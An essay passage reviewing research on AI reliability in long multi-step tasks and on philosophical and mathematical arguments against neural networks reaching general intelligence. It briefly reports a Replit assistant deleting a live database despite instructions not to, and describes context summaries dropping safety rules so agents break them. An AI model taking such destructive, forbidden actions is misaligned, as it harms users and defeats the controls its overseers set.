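A model can fail at a long task because it doesn't know what to do or because it makes a mistake while carrying it out. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separated these causes by removing any need to plan. The researchers gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model got one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

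Nearly all the models got the first turn right. When they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best model in the main test, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

When a model can't correct its mistakes, its chance of completing a task falls as the number of steps grows. If it gets each step right with probability p, it has a 50% chance of completing ln 0.5 ÷ ln p steps without a mistake. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%.

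In practice, accuracy also fell as the task went on, whereas people tend to improve as they repeat a task. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns, and found that the models made more mistakes after mistakes were added to it. This makes some sense for networks that learned to continue text in the way it began, since a text full of errors usually continues with more.

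Letting the models reason before they answered fixed this problem, but making them larger did not. Reasoning also let them complete far more steps in a single answer. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four without reasoning, while R1, which DeepSeek built from it, managed more than 100, and GPT-5 managed over 2,100.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system gives each move to several fresh copies of a model, which receive only the information needed for that move. Each copy proposes an answer, and the system accepts one when it leads every other answer by a set number of votes. It also discards answers that are badly formatted or unusually long, because these are more likely to be wrong.

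If each copy is right with probability p and all the wrong copies agree with one another, the vote picks the right move with probability

pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If a model has a 99% chance of getting each move right, a single copy will probably make a mistake within the first hundred moves. If copies vote on each move until one option leads by three votes, the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is 34%. Requiring a lead of four raises it to 99%. A fairly small model without special training in reasoning was enough.

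Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had also divided the puzzle into stages, but without any votes, so an early mistake ruined every later stage. *LEAD* (2026) similarly found that breaking a long task into parts is necessary for stable results, and that larger models make fewer mistakes per step but their mistakes still add up. The million-move result is limited, however, because people had decided what counted as one step, and nobody can divide the job of running a hospital into a million small questions with one right answer each.

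### Reliability in 2026

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked on 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding facts on the web, and 26 customer service tasks, such as changing a flight booking. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly.

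| What they measured | How | Trend in newer models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same outcome each time | Five runs of every task | Little improvement; smaller models often do as well or better |
| Same result when reworded | Five versions of each request | Modest improvement, with large differences between models |
| Coping with faults | Tools that fail 20% of the time, or data in a new format | Most models already do well |
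| Confidence that matches accuracy | Models rate their own work | Clear improvement |
| Telling successes from failures | The same ratings | Better in customer service, no clear gain on assistant tasks |
| Obeying rules | A model reviews each run for violations | Fewer violations |

A model can cope with a broken tool but make mistakes when a request changes from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". This is odd because a person would find the broken tool harder.

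The consistency score for each task over repeated runs is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The steady agent described above would get 1 and the erratic one 0.36, but a model that always fails would also get 1. If a new model succeeds in 80% of runs on a task its predecessor never solved, the score for that task drops from 1 to 0.36, though any user would prefer the new model. This may partly explain why smaller models look so consistent. Even so, the newest models still can't be relied on to repeat a success.

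The severity of failures matters as well as their number. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents do no harm but a few are catastrophic. If 999 failures out of 1,000 cost $10 each and one costs $1 million, the average cost is about $1,010, but a sample of 100 failures has a 90% chance of including only $10 failures. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. For comparison, American aviation authorities aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. Even 1,000 test runs without a disaster can't rule out, with 95% confidence, a disaster rate of almost 3 in 1,000.

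Newer models still get worse as tasks get longer. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event must cause the next. On one part of the test, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high at 13 steps as it did on short sequences. Claude Fable 5.1 fell by about the same proportion when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Astra's score fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's tool, Codex. The software around the model made a large difference, as it did to Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3.

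That software can also introduce faults. To keep a long job within the model's limits, it often replaces the earlier part of the record with a summary. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes research showing that such summaries can drop safety rules from the start of a job. A rule like "never delete customer files" may not come up for hours, so a summary that keeps only what seems useful for the task leaves it out, and the model then breaks the rule because it is no longer in the record.

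### Slips and missing concepts

Some people take these failures as proof that the networks never understood what they were doing. Others see them as ordinary engineering faults, similar to those people have. Few people could write out 1,023 moves of the Tower of Hanoi without an error, but nobody would conclude from this that they didn't understand the puzzle. Organisations use checklists, second opinions and written records to get reliable work from unreliable people, and much the same methods work on models.

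Asking a model the same question many times and taking a vote on the answers can help distinguish a slip from a missing concept, because voting removes scattered mistakes but not shared ones. By this test, the Tower of Hanoi failures were mostly slips, since voting removed them even over a million moves. The same goes for the errors in running totals, which fell greatly once models could write out their working.

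KataGo appears to fail because it lacks a concept. The failure recurs in game after game and persists even when KataGo searches millions of lines of play, and training against one form of the ring gives poor protection against the next. KataGo seems to have learned rules about groups of stones that work in almost every game between strong players, but not the general idea that a beginner has.

River Crossing is harder to classify. The reasoning models that Apple tested broke the rules within a few moves, which looks as if they didn't understand them. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve the same small cases that year. A weakness that looks deep in one model can be absent from the next, so it is risky to generalize from the failures of a few models to all neural networks.

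Correct answers can also mislead people about how a system works. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and cites as a warning Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out correct answers with a hoof, but a psychologist showed that he was watching his questioners, who unknowingly relaxed when the count was right. He failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had answered correctly for years before this was discovered, just as KataGo had won games for years before its weakness was found.

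The comparison with human error also omits learning after a loss. A person who loses a game to the ring attack will probably watch for it in the next one, but a frozen network and all its copies will lose the same way every time until the developers retrain them.

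## Arguments that neural networks cannot reach general intelligence

Some critics argue that mathematics, the nature of computation or the design of neural networks makes it impossible for any future network to reach general intelligence. Such arguments need premises that hold for future systems as well as current ones.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert proved that, averaged over every possible world, no learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other. Researchers call this and similar results no-free-lunch theorems.

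Suppose the sun has risen every day so far, and three forecasters predict whether it will rise on each of the next two days. The table shows how many correct predictions each forecaster makes in each of the four possible worlds.

| What happens | Forecast: two sunrises | Forecast: no sunrises | Forecast: a sunrise on the second day only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The sun rises on both days | 2 | 0 | 1 |
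| It rises on the first day only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It rises on the second day only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| It rises on neither day | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Every column adds up to 4, so each forecaster averages one correct prediction out of two. Using past sunrises doesn't raise that average, because it weights a world where the sun stops rising the same as one where it keeps rising.

One argument against AGI uses the no free lunch theorem, which states that no method beats guessing on average over all problems. According to this argument, general intelligence requires learning well whatever the problem, so no method can be generally intelligent. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) uses the theorem more narrowly. It argues that a network's design contains assumptions about what its data will be like, and that adding parameters doesn't change them, so a larger network may not do any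 better on problems that don't fit those assumptions.

The theorem averages over all possible worlds, but a forecaster works in only one. If the world where the sun rises on both days has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the forecaster who expects two sunrises will average 1.96 correct predictions and the one who expects none will average 0.04. Nearly all the worlds in the theorem's average have no pattern to learn. Of all possible sequences of 100 yes-or-no events, fewer than one in a thousand have a description more than ten bits shorter than the sequence itself.

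A learning method can do well if its assumptions suit the world it works in. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) gives the example of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. This design seems to make natural images particularly easy to learn.

The theorem also applies to brains, so if it ruled out general intelligence in machines, it would rule it out in people too. It does rule out a learner that beats all others in every conceivable world, but no ordinary definition of AGI requires one. Bui's version of the argument is harder to dismiss, because nobody can prove that the assumptions in today's networks suit every problem people care about. But language models handle a growing range of tasks, which shows that those assumptions suit a great many problems.

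### Whether training can find the right weights

According to the universal approximation theorem, a network with enough units can approximate any continuous function over a limited range, much as enough short straight lines can follow any curve. People sometimes cite this theorem as a reason to expect AGI from large networks. Bui rightly objects that it guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

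Finding weights that fit a set of examples can be very hard even for a tiny network. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 proof by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest that, for networks with two hidden units and one output, deciding whether any weights would classify a given set of examples correctly is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves an NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

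However, *The Mathematics of AI Winters* acknowledges that the proof concerns the worst case. Developers also need only a low loss, not perfect weights, and they can often make training easier by using a larger network than the task requires.

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a proof aimed directly at AGI. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect samples of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Dr Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than a set limit, that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would. If 2 out of 10 possible responses are human-like, guessing succeeds 20% of the time, and the program has to do only a little better. The proof that this is intractable, meaning that the time it takes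 grows impossibly fast as situations become more complex, has four steps.

1. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable. The solver gets samples of inputs with yes-or-no answers, and a promise that either some short, efficient program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The solver has to say which is true.
2. Suppose that a fast method could do Dr Ingenia's job. Someone could then run it on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting program on new samples.
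3. If the program got 600 out of 1,000 right, the answers would almost certainly have a pattern. If repeated attempts never did noticeably better than 500, they almost certainly wouldn't.
4. This would make Perfect-vs-Chance easy, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So no fast method can do Dr Ingenia's job.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in "the next few decades or so" will be a "decoy", which looks human-like but fails under rigorous testing. They also rule out building a mind in parts. If engineers could quickly model language, reasoning and perception separately and then join them together, they would have a fast way to model the whole. Van Rooij repeated the conclusion in 2026. Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* quotes her as saying that even with astronomical resources, companies "won't even be able to get close".

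Guerzhoy found a gap in the proof. Dr Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from almost any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method could be excellent at learning human behaviour and still be useless on those samples, because human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players' moves follow the rules of chess, and people rarely write random strings of letters.

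Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with other tasks to show that the argument must be wrong. The same reasoning would prove that no network can learn to classify photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although networks have done so since 2012. It would even prove that no method can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

One could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out algorithms whose results are very hard to learn from examples, such as those used for encryption. But people usually need pen and paper for these, and the task may become much easier if the training data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out a secret key, no learner could predict the result, but that would reveal nothing interesting about intelligence. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that human behaviour can't be learned.

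Language models provide some direct evidence, since writing is a kind of human behaviour. DeepMind's Chinchilla gave the correct next token, out of about 32,000, a typical probability of 14%, more than 4,000 times what random guessing would give. This is far more than "slightly better than chance", though it doesn't amount to human-like behaviour in every situation.

A valid proof would still leave open whether machines could outdo people, because a system doesn't have to behave like a person to do a task well. AlphaGo Zero predicted professionals' moves less accurately than a network trained on human games, but it was much better at winning.

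### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so exact that a computer could check whether a proof follows them. Gödel showed how to construct a statement, G, that amounts to "this statement can't be proved in this system". If the system could prove G, it would contradict itself. So a consistent system can't prove G, which means G is true.

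In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used this result to argue that minds are not machines:

1. Every machine is a formal system of this kind.
2. A consistent machine capable of arithmetic can't prove its own G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So no machine is a complete model of the human mind.

The argument's weak point is its claim about the mathematician, who knows only that G is true if the system is consistent. Systems of the usual kind can prove that conditional statement too. To know that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that the system is consistent, and people can be wrong about this even for systems far simpler than a mind. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, trusted the system he designed until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902.

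People have similar blind spots. Lucas couldn't consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but that doesn't make them more intelligent than Lucas.

The physicist Roger Penrose later defended a more elaborate version, in which mathematicians suppose that they are a particular formal system and then contradict this by discovering a truth that the system cannot prove. Bui describes Selmer Bringsjord's reply that there is no contradiction, because recognising that a statement is true under some interpretation is different from proving it within the system.

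The theorem also probably doesn't apply to what a language model writes. The computer running the model follows exact rules, but the model's statements don't all follow from one consistent set of axioms. The model makes mistakes and contradicts itself, as people do. Even if Lucas were right, machines could still do nearly all the mathematics that people do. AI systems helped to solve famous open problems in 2026, which didn't require settling whether he was right.

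### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a closed room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle looks up the symbols and passes back the answers the rulebook prescribes, and the people outside think they are dealing with a Chinese speaker. He can follow all the rules without understanding any Chinese. A computer program also works on symbols without regard to their meaning, so Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

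The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Bui considers the reply partly right, because a component can do its job without understanding what happens at a higher level. But Bui agrees with Searle that merely turning inputs into outputs is not understanding.

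The Chinese room story is persuasive partly because a rulebook sounds simple. Bui's account treats the rulebook as a lookup table, but nobody could make one large enough. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. The rulebook would instead have to contain a method for working out answers. If Searle did GPT-3's arithmetic by hand at one operation a second, producing one token would take him about 11,000 years. People have no experience of anything like this, so their intuitions about whether it involves understanding are weak evidence.

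Searle's Chinese room argument has little bearing on whether networks could exceed human ability. He assumes that the room answers questions as well as a native speaker and denies only that it understands them, so a machine could lack understanding and still diagnose a disease correctly.

René Descartes argued in the seventeenth century that a machine might cry out when someone touched it but could never arrange words to answer the meaning of everything people said to it. He thought a machine would need a separate mechanism for each action, whereas reason works in all kinds of situations. Bui thinks this argument still applies to language models because they can do only what their designers built in. Yet language models do answer whatever people say to them, if not always well, and their designers don't build a mechanism for each task. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, began to check its own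 work during training, though no one had programmed it to.

### Fixed interfaces and frozen weights

Sublime argued in 2024 that the basic design of neural networks makes them a poor route to AGI, for three reasons.

One argument is that a network's inputs and outputs are fixed, so it can't handle a new kind of information unless developers retrain it from scratch. But a fixed interface can serve an unlimited range of tasks. A model that reads and writes text can run programs, search databases and control a robot through written commands. People also manage with a fixed set of senses. Retraining from scratch isn't always necessary either. By 2022 researchers had enabled trained language models to process images by attaching a separate image network and training the connections between the two.

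Another objection is that networks learn by following the slope of an objective function, such as the loss. Sublime argues that a suitable function is hard to write when nobody knows the best answer, and that learning this way doesn't suit strict rules or structured information. Objectives are indeed hard to write for work that no program can check. But the measure of success doesn't need a slope, because the training procedure can instead adjust the probabilities of the network's actions. AlphaGo Zero learned this way from wins and losses, and R1-Zero from answers that were right or wrong.

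The third reason is that repeated self-training must stall. Sublime represents all possible problems as a line and measures how far a system's abilities extend beyond its training examples. For a fixed design, this distance shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows, so each round of training on the system's own output adds less.

Sublime assumes this property without deriving it, and the property doesn't imply a low limit on ability. Suppose a system can solve 10% of all problems, and each round of training adds half of those that remain. The first three gains are 45, 22.5 and 11.25 percentage points. Later gains shrink towards zero, but the system approaches 100%. Shrinking gains count against endless growth within one design, but they don't show where growth will stop. Developers can also use an old network's output to train a new one of a different design.

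A better objection, from Bui, is that a trained network is static. Bui argues that it doesn't really learn, because an algorithm outside the network changes it, whereas learning should be part of how the system itself works. If AGI requires continued learning, a frozen network alone can't be AGI, even if notes make up for some of what it lacks.

Bui also describes current systems as "interpolators", which fill in gaps between examples but can't go beyond them. A simple network can fail this way. Suppose it learns to square numbers between −1 and 1, using units that replace negative values with zero. Far outside that range, its output follows a straight line. If the line continues at the slope the curve had at 1, the network will give 5 for the square of 3 instead of 9. But a language model can write a program that multiplies any number by itself, so the simple network's limit doesn't automatically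 apply to a network that can write down the rule behind the examples.

### Scientific reasoning

Levine argues in *Cargo Cult AI*, an essay in ACM Queue, that general intelligence requires the ability to think scientifically. Scientists look for causes and for laws that apply well beyond the original observations, whereas neural networks find correlations and predict accurately only in situations like those in their training. Levine concludes that neural networks will not reach AGI without new kinds of algorithm.

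One of Levine's examples is a network trained on the planetary observations of the astronomer Tycho Brahe. It could predict where the known planets would appear from Earth, but not how planets move around another star. Johannes Kepler used the same observations to find laws that apply to other orbits, and Isaac Newton found laws that also cover falling apples.

This is a fair description of a network that has only received tables of planetary positions. A language model is different because it can propose an equation, write a program to test it, and revise the equation when its predictions fail. During the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra tried out actions and wrote down rules for how unfamiliar objects behaved, which is a simple form of experiment.

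Acting on the world also helps to separate causes from correlations. A barometer falls before a storm, so records alone might suggest that the falling needle causes the storm. An agent that can run experiments could push the needle down by hand and see that this doesn't cause a storm, but a network that can only read records can't make this test.

Levine also asks whether anyone could work out the shape of a drum from its sound. Mathematicians proved in the 1990s that drums of different shapes can make exactly the same sound, so more recordings can't always reveal the shape. The example shows that some questions need a proof rather than more data, but it is less convincing as evidence of a limit on neural networks, since they can now write proofs.

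### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence. His argument is roughly that people and animals learn how the physical world works mainly by watching it and acting in it, and that text leaves out most of this knowledge. An agent must also predict the consequences of its actions in order to plan, whereas a language model learns to predict the next token. In his view, making the model larger won't supply the missing knowledge or the ability to plan.

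LeCun supports this with an estimate of how much children see. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain roughly 2 million bytes a second, that comes to

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes,

which is at least as much data as the text used to train a large language model.

In 2022 LeCun proposed building systems around a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change. The network would predict a summary of what comes next, leaving out unpredictable details. Given video from a moving car, for instance, it might predict that the car in front will brake without predicting how every leaf on the roadside trees will move. The system would use the world model to compare possible actions before choosing one.

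In 2025 Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, reported a test of this approach. Its researchers trained a network on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. The network could plan movements for robot arms that picked up and moved objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data. LeCun left the company soon afterwards to develop such systems.

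The premise about text is too strong. People constantly describe physical events, so text contains much indirect information about them. Many newer models also train on pictures and video, and models that reason before they answer can compare possible actions in words. LeCun may still be right that this is an inefficient way to learn physical skills. Success at mathematics and programming does little to settle that question.

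### What the critics predicted

| Critic | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| van Rooij and colleagues | For decades, no system will come close to human behaviour, or even to one broad ability such as language | Mostly still open, but language models already predict human writing far better than chance |
| Sublime | Networks will stay limited to a narrow range of tasks and can't learn to use symbols and rules | Overtaken: single models write programs and formal proofs, answer questions and operate software |
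| Bui | Current kinds of network won't become AGI at any scale | Open, and dependent on the definition |
| Bui | Nobel-level research every few days is not a realistic prospect any time soon | Overtaken in mathematics, where 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems fell in six months, about one every six days |
| Levine | Networks can't make accurate predictions in situations very different from their training | Overtaken for unfamiliar games, but shifts in conditions still cause failures |
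| LeCun | No model trained on text will learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Overtaken well before 2026 |
| LeCun | Larger language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence | Open |

Most of the failed predictions were about specific things that networks would be unable to do. The predictions that remain open are broader and harder to test, so the lack of a refutation is only weak evidence for them. Bui's point about frozen weights is an exception, because it is specific and still true of the leading language models.

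### AGI as a myth

Milton Mueller of the Georgia Institute of Technology argued in 2025 that AGI is a myth that distracts governments from the actual uses of computing. He objects to the concept itself, which he thinks rests on fallacies about unlimited generality and human likeness.

Mueller argues that no machine could be an AGI, because every machine serves particular purposes within particular limits and an AGI would have to be free of such limits. The no-free-lunch theorems support the claim that no learner can be good at everything. But most definitions of AGI require only that a machine can do roughly the range of tasks that people can, and people have limits too. Mueller's argument works against an all-purpose superior mind, but it does not rule out a machine with the breadth of a well-educated adult.

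The objection about human likeness is that people who see a machine produce fluent language assume it must also have desires, a will of its own or an instinct to survive. The warning is reasonable, because evolution gave people those drives and training won't necessarily produce the same ones. It doesn't show a limit on what machines can do, though, since chess engines have no ambition and still beat every human player.

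### Three different conclusions

People often confuse three claims: that no machine can reach general intelligence, that no neural network can, and that present designs can't. A proof of the first would also prove the other two, but a fault in present designs doesn't prove that no machine can reach general intelligence.

Lucas's argument applies to all machines and Searle's to all computer programs, but Searle's concerns understanding, not ability. Neither gives a good reason to think that machines couldn't do what people do. The brain is a physical system, so anyone who thinks machines couldn't match people needs to say what the brain does that no machine could reproduce.

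It is hard to defend the claim that some machine could reach general intelligence but no neural network could. Given enough memory and the ability to feed its outputs back in as inputs, a network can in principle carry out any computation that a computer can, so if a generally intelligent program exists, an equivalent network does too. The objection must therefore be that no practical training procedure would find that network. The proof by van Rooij and colleagues would have supported this objection for systems that learn from human behaviour, but it would have applied equally to every other learning method.

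The case against present designs is the strongest of the three. Sublime and Bui write about neural networks in general, but fixed interfaces and frozen weights are choices that designers could change. Bui's proposal keeps artificial neurons, gives them more varied types and connections, and builds learning into the system. A network that kept learning during use without losing its old skills would answer much of Bui's objection. LeCun's world models are also neural networks.
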